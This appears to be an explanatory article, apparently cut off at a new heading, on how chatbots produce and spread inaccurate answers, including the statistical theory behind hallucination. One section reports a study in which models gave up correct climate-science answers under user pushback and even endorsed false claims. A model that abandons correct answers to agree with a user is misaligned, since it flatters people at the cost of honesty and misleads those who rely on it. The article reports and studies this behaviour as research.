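# Inaccurate answers from AI chatbots and how their errors spread

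## What happens when a chatbot answers a question?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a developer sets those numbers by running the model over a vast collection of text. Chatbots can answer a wide range of questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods in the same fluent prose. People act on some of these falsehoods, repeat them and publish them, and the published text can reach chatbots again through web search or the training of later models.

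### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "When did the Alder Street library open?" The correct answer is 1921. The library is fictional, and so are the numbers about it below.

The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones. In a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, Jiang (2026) splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives researchers the rule of thumb that 1,000 English words make roughly 1,300 tokens.

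Each token has its own list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic that mix information between tokens. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", for example, the numbers for "it" take on information from "animal". The model then produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

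In Jiang's illustration, the model is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability of 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa", with the rest spread over other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next. A 200-word answer takes about 260 rounds. Many current models also use this loop to generate intermediate steps, known as reasoning, before the answer. This often improves results on hard problems.

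The software normally picks each token partly by chance. At a low setting of what is called temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. The same question can therefore get different answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can continue with "right", "around" or "back".

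Any of those will do. A date is less forgiving. Say the chatbot has got as far as "The Alder Street library opened in", and count each year as a single token for simplicity:

| Possible next token | Probability | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.31 | False |
| 1921 | 0.22 | True |
| 1908 | 0.17 | False |
| 1934 | 0.12 | False |
| All other years together | 0.15 | False |
| Anything that is not a year | 0.03 | Depends on what follows |

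Years take up 0.97 of the probability because a year usually follows these words. The sentence will almost certainly be grammatical and relevant, but a random draw produces a false date three times in four. Lowering the temperature makes things worse in this case, because the software then picks 1912 nearly every time, and a user who asks again to check the answer is likely to get the same wrong year. The wording doesn't reveal the error, since "opened in 1912" reads as well as "opened in 1921". Once the chatbot has written 1912, the model uses that year to predict what comes next, so the answer may go on to describe a ceremony in 1912 as well.

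Other questions leave much less room for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. After "The capital of France is", a model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris".

### Where the probabilities come from

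Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a very large collection. The training program shows the model a passage, has it assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and compares these with the token that follows. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

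The loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. It equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.41, the loss is 0.89 (using natural logarithms). If the probability were 0.90, the loss would be 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks on thousands of processors.

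Jiang has students do the same on a small scale, with a model of 10,688 weights that learns letter by letter from 28 lines of text. Over 300 training steps, the loss falls from 3.51 to 0.35. The model then writes "aurora trains models", which makes some sense, and "aurora trains weighs context", which doesn't make sense even though every word is spelled correctly.

A large model learns much more than spelling, because facts help it predict text. It can give "Paris" a high probability in the right place only if its weights somehow encode which city is the capital of France. But the loss measures how well the model matches text, so training favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the sentences in the collection aren't labeled true or false. Even a collection with no falsehoods would leave a model prone to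 some errors, for statistical reasons. The collection also ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, but a model may still produce a plausible account of later events.

Pretraining alone does not turn a model into a chatbot. An explainer on post-training from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model that did little more than continue text. Given the question "Why do people like golden retrievers?", it might respond with "Why do people like poodles?", which would be a good continuation on a web page of links to common questions.

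Post-training turns such a model into an assistant using examples, ratings and rewards. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on selected dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This stage uses relatively little text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example with about 0.6 billion tokens of these dialogues against 4 trillion in pretraining, or one token for every 6,700. Developers then often have people compare the model's answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the result and issue the reward. Post-training for reasoning can take half of all the computing that goes into a model, according to O'Reilly.

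Most of a model's information about, say, the French Revolution comes from pretraining. Post-training can add some facts, but it mainly affects which information the model uses and how it presents it. A wrong answer about history therefore probably comes from pretraining, but the practical fix may be post-training, where developers can teach a model to search the web or to write "I don't know".

There is some direct evidence that the later stages make a model more reliable. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published copies of it from several points in post-training, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared them. Training on preferred and rejected answers, which came after supervised fine-tuning, raised both the number of claims that the evidence supported and the number of refusals to answer. A further stage with automatically checked rewards raised the share of supported claims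 again. The model was small, with 7 billion weights, and was still not fully reliable after these stages.

### Stored knowledge and retrieval

So far the chatbot has answered the library question from stored knowledge, which is whatever training left in the model's weights. The weights contain no list of facts that anyone could read and correct. Even if the library's opening date was rare or absent in the training text, the model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software still picks one.

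In retrieval, the system searches the web or a set of documents before answering and gives the model what it finds along with the question. The model still generates its answer token by token, but the retrieved text now influences the probabilities. If that text includes the library's own history page, the probability of "1921" might rise from 0.22 to 0.95. The model's weights don't change, so without the page the probabilities return to what they were.

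According to Jiang, someone who asks a chatbot how to submit a job to Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne, may get confidently worded instructions for the wrong scheduling software. The lab therefore runs an assistant that looks up Argonne's user guides before it answers. This assistant still carries a warning that its responses may not be accurate, complete or current.

Many chatbots now search the web by default. Sharpton and colleagues treat this as the normal case, but they argue that search moves the problem of checking without removing it. A model can misread an accurate page or repeat a mistake from an unreliable one. If the search turns up a site that wrongly gives 1912 as the year of an event, the chatbot is more likely to give that year than it would have been without searching.

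### Kinds of wrong answer, and of not answering

An error is any answer that is false, outdated, unsupported by its stated source, or misleading because of what it omits. For example, a chatbot makes an error if it gives last year's opening hours as today's. It also makes an error if a parent asks how much medicine to give a child and it gives the correct adult dose without saying that the dose is for adults.

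A hallucination is one kind of error, a plausible but false statement presented as fact. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also count answers that contradict themselves as hallucinations, and many people use the word for any mistake a chatbot makes. The narrower sense is more useful because the parent's misleading answer and Kalai's invented birthdays need different remedies.

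Abstention means saying "I don't know", or asking for more information, instead of answering. For the question about the library, "Which town is the library in?" would have been a good abstention. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" None of them abstained, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

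Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that were given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.31 on many questions like the one about the library, and that answer is correct about 31% of the time, the model is well calibrated on those questions even though it gets most of them wrong. Good calibration would help users a great deal if the chatbot told them how uncertain its answer was, but they typically see "1912" without the 0.31. The wording is little help either, since according to Sharpton and colleagues, chatbots present invented references as fluently and confidently as real ones.

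Information harm is damage that comes from people or systems relying on false or misleading information. A traveller who believes a chatbot that wrongly says no visa is needed may lose the money spent on a flight. The harm depends as much on how the information is used as on the error itself. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator. Sharpton and colleagues warn that chatbot errors in biomedical research can also harm patients who never used a chatbot, by passing through literature reviews and clinical guidelines into their care.

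### How a wrong answer travels

People can repeat a chatbot's wrong answer. For example, a student can copy the date "1912" into a web page on local history, and readers can pass it on. A chatbot that searches the web can then find the student's page and give 1912 with a link as support. A developer can also include the page in the training data of a later model. Repeatedly training new models on text from earlier ones raises a separate worry called model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety.

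Errors can enter a chatbot through ordinary training. OpenAI lists publicly available web pages among its sources of training data, along with material from users and human trainers. It also increasingly uses synthetic data, which includes text that its own models generate for training. OpenAI filters web text for hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that compile personal information, but these categories don't cover a neat, well-meant page that gives the wrong year.

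A chatbot does not normally learn from a conversation while it is going on. If the user objects that the library opened in 1921, the correction becomes part of the text the model works from, and the rest of that chat may well use the right date. But the weights of a deployed model are static, as MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge* explains, so someone else who asks about the library a minute later gets an answer based on the old probabilities. Writing "1912" once also does not make the model more likely to write it for the next person.

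Developers may use feedback from conversations to train new versions of a model, but they do so in a separate phase, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Some chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves notes from one chat and adds them to the model's input in another. A false note can reappear this way without any change to the model's weights. So a model takes in its own earlier answers only when a system retrieves them, stores them in memory or uses them in later training.

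But the gap between use and training can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that Cursor retrained on users' reactions to its work. The company collected billions of tokens from these interactions, turned the reactions into rewards, adjusted the model's weights and tested the result before release. The cycle took about five hours, so the model could change during a programmer's workday.

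## What kinds of mistakes do chatbots make?

Some chatbot errors are simple, such as the wrong opening year for a library, which a reader can check against a single reliable page. Others are harder to spot, such as an answer that was true until last month, or a real article cited for a finding it doesn't contain. These errors have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### Invented facts

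On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek about "PGGB", and each chatbot invented an expansion. A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain. Two of the invented answers, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", at least fit the letters. Claude's answer, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", doesn't, and Claude contradicted it by adding that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A careful reader could reject Claude's answer without knowing anything about PGGB, but couldn't rule out the other two that way.

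The paper doesn't make clear whether any of the three chatbots searched the web first. If they didn't, a search might have filled the gaps in stored knowledge shown by their inventions, but if they did, the search failed too. Chatbots make the same kind of error when they invent references to court cases and journal articles.

### Real sources, false contents

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Claude to summarise a paper. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that this was easy to catch because Illingworth had written the paper, with Kirsten Jack. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. The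 study was qualitative, so it interpreted what people wrote and did not measure an effect. It did not study memory, and the figure of 27% does not appear in it. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

The paper is real, so someone would have had to open it, not just check that it exists, to find the error. Illingworth notes that a figure as precise as 27% makes a sentence seem already checked, and doubts that the mistake would have been visible in a summary of anyone else's work.

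Illingworth finds that the chatbots have improved since then and no longer supply references that don't exist. They still overclaim, however, in summaries that go further than the source. A summary may report a correlation as a cause, for example, or present a limitation of the study as a key finding. Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did. If a text said that a drug helped the patients in one trial, the summary might say that the drug helps patients. One part of the study used 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised, and summaries from three models were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalisations. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, although Claude models stayed close to the originals.

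A chatbot can also get a document wrong when the relevant passage is in its prompt. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, includes one test of this. The researchers gave models a scientific claim and a piece of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported or contradicted the claim. Even the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77% of the time, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). When a model says that a passage supports a claim the passage contradicts, its answer conflicts with text already in the prompt, so searching for the passage wouldn't help.

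### Outdated and incomplete answers

Some wrong answers used to be right. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a benchmark that looks for these as well as for plain falsehoods. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers then marked the responses by hand against five criteria:

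- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency from day to day and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or did not account for changes to a policy or figure. People who ask what they are entitled to can lose money or rights as a result. Search can supply the new figure, but only if the system looks for it and uses the newer page instead of the older one.

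Several models also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. For example (this one is not from Full Fact), England charges many patients for prescriptions while the other three nations provide them free, so "You have to pay for prescriptions in the UK" is wrong for someone in Glasgow. A chatbot could avoid this mistake by adding a caveat or asking where the user lives.

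Chatbots also make mistakes about elections. In September 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, tested chatbots on questions about voting in the United States. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports some false answers, such as the model Muse Spark twice giving Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. A larger group, 16% of responses, was accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or the options for proving identity. ISD counts these separately from inaccurate and outdated responses, which it considers capable of misleading voters. This distinction is hard to maintain, because someone who follows accurate instructions but misses a deadline the chatbot didn't mention can't vote either.

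### Different answers to the same question

Full Fact's title refers to a chatbot that can be wrong one day and right the next. The charity found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. As the library example showed, the software's random choice of tokens can by itself make an unchanged model give two different dates.

A chatbot's answer can also change because the web has changed. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online, and by August 2026 it had identified 39 major errors in five months. One AI-generated picture seemed to show a cabin window on a Ryanair flight where a passenger was nearly sucked out, and most of the models asked about it wrongly called it real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others went on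 giving incorrect information. The corrected answers were better because someone had checked the claims in the meantime, but when two answers differ because of random choice, a user has no reason to prefer the second.

Accuracy also varies with the language of the question. In the UNESCO and UCL study, average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, then in at least one case in ten a model was right in English and wrong in Swahili. Few users would notice, because they would have to ask the same question in both languages.

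### Slips of counting and reasoning

A model may have all the information it needs and still work out the wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the false statement "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". The word itself shows how many Ls it has, but a model receives text as tokens, which may cover several letters at once. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor representation of the problem. Adding more facts to the training data would not fix that.

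In a more consequential failure, the models in the climate study averaged 33.8% on questions about whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Guessing among the three options would give 33.3%. For example, if a carbon tax and a ban on coal power would each close the same ten power stations, the two together would still close only ten, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the study used 656 such questions and took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator of how policies affect emissions and warming.

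The best models scored between 88 and 96% on textbook questions about climate science, but the average score on designing policy packages was near chance. A user who tests a chatbot with a few textbook questions would therefore trust its policy package too much. Some individual models may have done better than the average, and a "correct" answer here is one that agrees with a simulator, which is itself built on assumptions.

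### Giving up a correct answer

The same study also tested how chatbots respond when a user objects to a correct answer. The researchers challenged 15 models in stages, first simply disagreeing, then claiming expertise and presenting made-up evidence. All 15 gave up correct answers, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first objection. Kitson's article instead gives this figure as a share of the models. The figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the models abandoned. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports a UCL finding that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated objections. If the models started at about 90% accuracy, Kitson's figure for neutral questions, they gave up more than a third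 of their correct answers.

This kind of error makes a common way of checking answers unreliable. Someone who doubts an answer may type "I don't think that's right" and take a reversal as proof that the first answer was wrong. In this test, every reversal the researchers counted went from right to wrong. A chatbot that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly, but it would also reject valid corrections. Testing only correct answers can't show whether a model distinguishes good objections from bad ones. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, blames incentives that reward models for agreeing with users.

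### Against the prompt or against the world

Researchers have long sorted such errors into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The terms come from work on tasks such as summarisation, where a system must stay faithful to a source text. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something that can't be confirmed from it. Many people now use the terms more loosely, calling errors "intrinsic" if they contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict real-world facts.

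An answer can be "extrinsic" in one sense of the word but not the other. The table compares several answers with the text in the prompt and with real-world facts. For the first two answers, assume that Illingworth's paper was in the prompt.

| Answer | Compared with the prompt | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| A summary dates the 2018 paper to 2019 | Contradicts it | False |
| A summary adds a 27% gain in memory | Adds to it | False |
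| A summary adds a correct fact about an author | Adds to it | True |
| An answer repeats a mistake from a retrieved page | Agrees with it | False |
| A chatbot accepts a user's false objection | Agrees with the objection | False |
| A chatbot invents a meaning for PGGB without searching | Nothing to compare | False |

Under the older definition, the correct fact about an author is an extrinsic error. Whether including it is a mistake depends on the request. An editor who needs to know what a paper contains would want it removed, while a student who wants background might find it useful.

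When a chatbot retrieves web pages, faithfulness to the source can conflict with accuracy. If a page gives the wrong year for an event and the chatbot repeats it, the answer is faithful but false. If the chatbot gives the right year instead, it contradicts the source, which would count as an intrinsic error. A test that measures only faithfulness to retrieved pages would score the wrong answer higher. A user's mistaken objection creates the same problem, because it is also part of the prompt.

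Often nobody can tell what text the model was given. Illingworth doesn't mention whether Claude received the paper or only its title. If the prompt included the full text, the invented 27% would be a failure to stick to a document. If it included only the title, the figure would be a guess about a paper the model had memorized poorly or not at all, and supplying the text might have prevented it.

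### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers have stretched the word "hallucination" to cover most of these cases. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The others used the word for anything from bad reasoning to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

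Some researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation" to "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues avoid this dispute by dividing plausible texts into valid ones and errors, without classifying every borderline case. That is enough for a mathematical proof, but someone trying to fix a chatbot needs to know which errors a given method removes.

Kim and colleagues propose to find out by asking again. They rephrase a question that the model got wrong, taking care to add no hints, and also vary the instructions and the temperature. The outcome puts the question in one of three groups:

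- If any version gets the correct answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation".
- If no version gets the correct answer but the model admits uncertainty at least once, the result is "expressed uncertainty", which they don't count as hallucination.

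They tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions and no web search. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the failed questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed the model to reply "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same, at 64%. Allowing the models to abstain therefore mainly affected questions that they never got right. However, a failed question counted as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted not knowing the answer to even one version of it, so the models might still have answered many of those questions confidently when asked in the ordinary way.

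The groups also responded differently to correction. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Among the errors they detected, these seven corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The researchers suspect this rate was still low because the added material often lacked the missing fact. They recommend trying a few rephrasings before building a retrieval system, since some errors may not need one.

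The seven uncertainty-based detection methods gave their highest average hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore look effective by flagging answers like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912", where the reader already has a warning, even though people most need a detector for confident errors.

The test requires little evidence to conclude that a model has the right answer somewhere in its weights. The chatbot in the library example gives 1921, the true opening year, a probability of 0.22. If it draws ten answers at those odds, the chance that at least one is 1921 is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. The error would very probably count as a semantic illusion, even though a user who saw all ten answers would find mostly wrong years and might well pick 1912. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which versions they try, and that further attempts can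 turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

Their scheme also starts from questions with a single short answer that is either right or wrong. It could classify an outdated figure, probably as a confabulation if the model wasn't trained on the new one. But the answers ISD found to be accurate but missing deadlines would be marked correct, and so might a rule for England given to someone in Scotland, if the answer key made the same mistake.

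## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Chatbots learn some of their falsehoods from false text, so cleaning up the training data would reduce hallucination but not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards certain falsehoods even if every sentence it learns from is true. OpenAI released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

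The proof concerns models that predict text well after training on a large but limited collection, because some other models never state a falsehood. One could answer every question with "I don't know", and another could recite documents from its training data word for word. Pretraining rewards predicting new text, and both would be very bad at it. A model that matched the source of its training text exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an unrealistic amount of data.

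### The "Is it valid?" problem

A set of plausible texts, such as all statements that give a date for somebody's birthday, consists of a set of valid texts, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. "I don't know" counts as valid. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each set.

In a test that Kalai and colleagues call the "Is it valid?" problem, an examiner tosses a coin to choose a text. If it lands heads, the examiner draws a valid text from the same source as the training data, and if it lands tails, the examiner picks one of the errors at random. The test-taker sees the text and has to say whether it is valid. Someone who guesses will be wrong half the time.

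A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The rule is to answer "valid" if the model's probability for the text is above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. A model that knows its subject gives true statements much more than this and false ones much less, so the rule works well. Let *m* be the misclassification rate, the share of the examiner's texts that the rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

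error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the share of text from the training source that lies above the threshold of 1/|*E*| and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold.

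- Above it, the rule's mistakes are false statements that it accepts. The examiner shows each of these with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates each with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as they add to *m*.
- Below it, the rule's mistakes are true statements that it rejects. The examiner shows them half as often as they occur in the training source, so doubling their contribution to *m* gives the share of source text that lies below the threshold. The model's own output falls below the threshold equally often, give or take δ. Little of that output can be true, because there are only |*V*| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is false.

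Adding the two parts gives the formula.

Suppose a model has read nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The rule rejects all the dates, correctly for the false ones and wrongly for the true one, so *m* is 1/2. No probability is above the threshold, so δ is 0. Leaving "I don't know" aside, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Direct counting gives 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

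### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The formula would be of little use if δ were large. Pretraining keeps δ small because a large δ means the model could easily get better at predicting text.

Suppose 60% of the text from the training source lies above the threshold, but only 50% of the model's output does. The model's probability for every text above the threshold can be multiplied by 1.5, and all the probabilities then scaled down to add up to 1. This raises the model's share above the threshold to 0.75/1.25, or 60%, and lowers its average loss by about 0.02. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the gap between the two original shares, equals the size of the loss's slope when the multiplier is 1. If δ isn't close to zero, a simple adjustment would still lower the loss, and training will normally make it if the model is flexible enough.

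A small δ is a weak form of calibration and doesn't show that a model has learned any facts. The model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates had a δ of zero. A large δ doesn't make a model truthful either. If the training text always gives a date, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ of 1 and never errs, while one that always answers "7 March" has a δ of almost 1 and is wrong about 364 people in 365.

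### Facts that appear only once

A model can memorise the birthdays it reads, but it can't infer anyone else's, because no pattern links names to dates. Its error rate therefore depends on how often it is asked about people whose birthdays it never read. The mathematician Alan Turing found a method that can estimate this frequency from the birthdays it did read.

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because only those 20 butterflies would each belong to a new species for someone who had caught just the other 99.

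The same reasoning works for facts. The singleton rate, *s*, is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that are arbitrary, meaning that each question has one correct answer and all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If there are *N* training examples and |*E*| wrong answers to each question, then with a probability of at least 99%,

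error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In a supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the birthdays missing from the data as if chance picked them after training. They can do so because the model learns nothing about those dates in training. The rule will then be wrong half the time on average, however it has sorted the 365 dates into "valid" and "error". Doubling a half gives 1, so almost every date that the model offers for an unseen person counts as an error. The term with *N* allows for bad luck in the sample.

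Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, 2/|*E*| is 0.0055, and the term for bad luck is 0.0146. For a calibrated model, with δ = 0, the floor is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With less data the guarantee is weaker:

| Birthday statements | Term for bad luck | Floor at a singleton rate of 20% |
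|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The first row has no floor because the formula can't rule out a lucky result. This doesn't mean that a model trained on 10,000 birthdays makes fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is only slightly above the floor. It memorises every birthday it reads, even those it reads only once, and spreads its guesses evenly across the possible dates for everyone else. With 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. All its errors are about people who don't appear in the text, not the 20 million who appear once. The number who appear once is used only to estimate how often the missing people will come up. A real model that also forgets some of what it has read will do worse.

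Capital cities are at the other extreme. The training data mention them repeatedly, so their singleton rate is zero and sets no floor on the error rate. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, but not of a birthday that appears only in one obituary. A model can still get frequently repeated facts wrong for other reasons.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The formula already allows for such text, and a calibrated model abstains about as often as the text does. But writers abstain when they don't know something themselves. An obituary writer, for example, usually knows the date of birth, even if it appears nowhere else in the training text.

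### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%, in roughly a straight line.

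A perfectly calibrated model should have produced almost nothing but hallucinations at a singleton rate of 100%. The figure of 50% is compatible with the theory because the models also became less calibrated as singletons became more common, and poor calibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide and did not check it term by term, so their result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

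They also fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated more when the data had less repetition. To make the smaller T5 model overconfident on purpose, they took a set of biographies with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each towards the end of training. The model then hallucinated about 40% less, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. But in the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%.

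Repetition probably helped because the model then produced the repeated facts more often and wrote less often about those it had learned poorly. That makes text generated without a specific question more accurate, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a person whose facts weren't repeated. Still, the result casts doubt on the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data, which raises the share of facts that appear only once (the singleton rate).

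This is the main experimental support for the singleton account. The paper's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who first proposed the account. The models were small, and the transformers learned the biographies in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. If the relationship held for large models, developers could estimate hallucination rates from counts of their training data, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that this would work only for well-calibrated models.

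### Invented titles and miscounted letters

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known chatbot errors, but the singleton account explains them poorly. An article's title typically appears on the author's web page and CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other articles. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, conclude that few titles other than very recent ones should be singletons, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent any.

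Models may lack the capacity to store titles reliably because the same weights have to hold so many other kinds of information. A plain database built from the same training text would store them more reliably, so it can make sense to let a chatbot look up references even in documents it was trained on.

A model can be a poor classifier on the "Is it valid?" problem even when its training data contain the answer. The clearest example is the old trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model might have to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Because both prompts end in "out of", it has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it is trained on.

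Letter counting is a modern example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" every time, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word in chunks, something like D, EEP, SEE and K. According to OpenAI, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably because it first spells the word out letter by letter. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, V3 failed because of how it handled the word, not because it lacked information.

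The theorem covers both birthdays and letter counting, but it is more informative about birthdays because researchers can in principle calculate the singleton rate before anyone tests the model. They have no comparable measure for a poor representation, and usually identify the problem after seeing the errors. "The model stores titles badly" may be true, but it would fit almost any error the singleton rate fails to predict.

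### Strong associations

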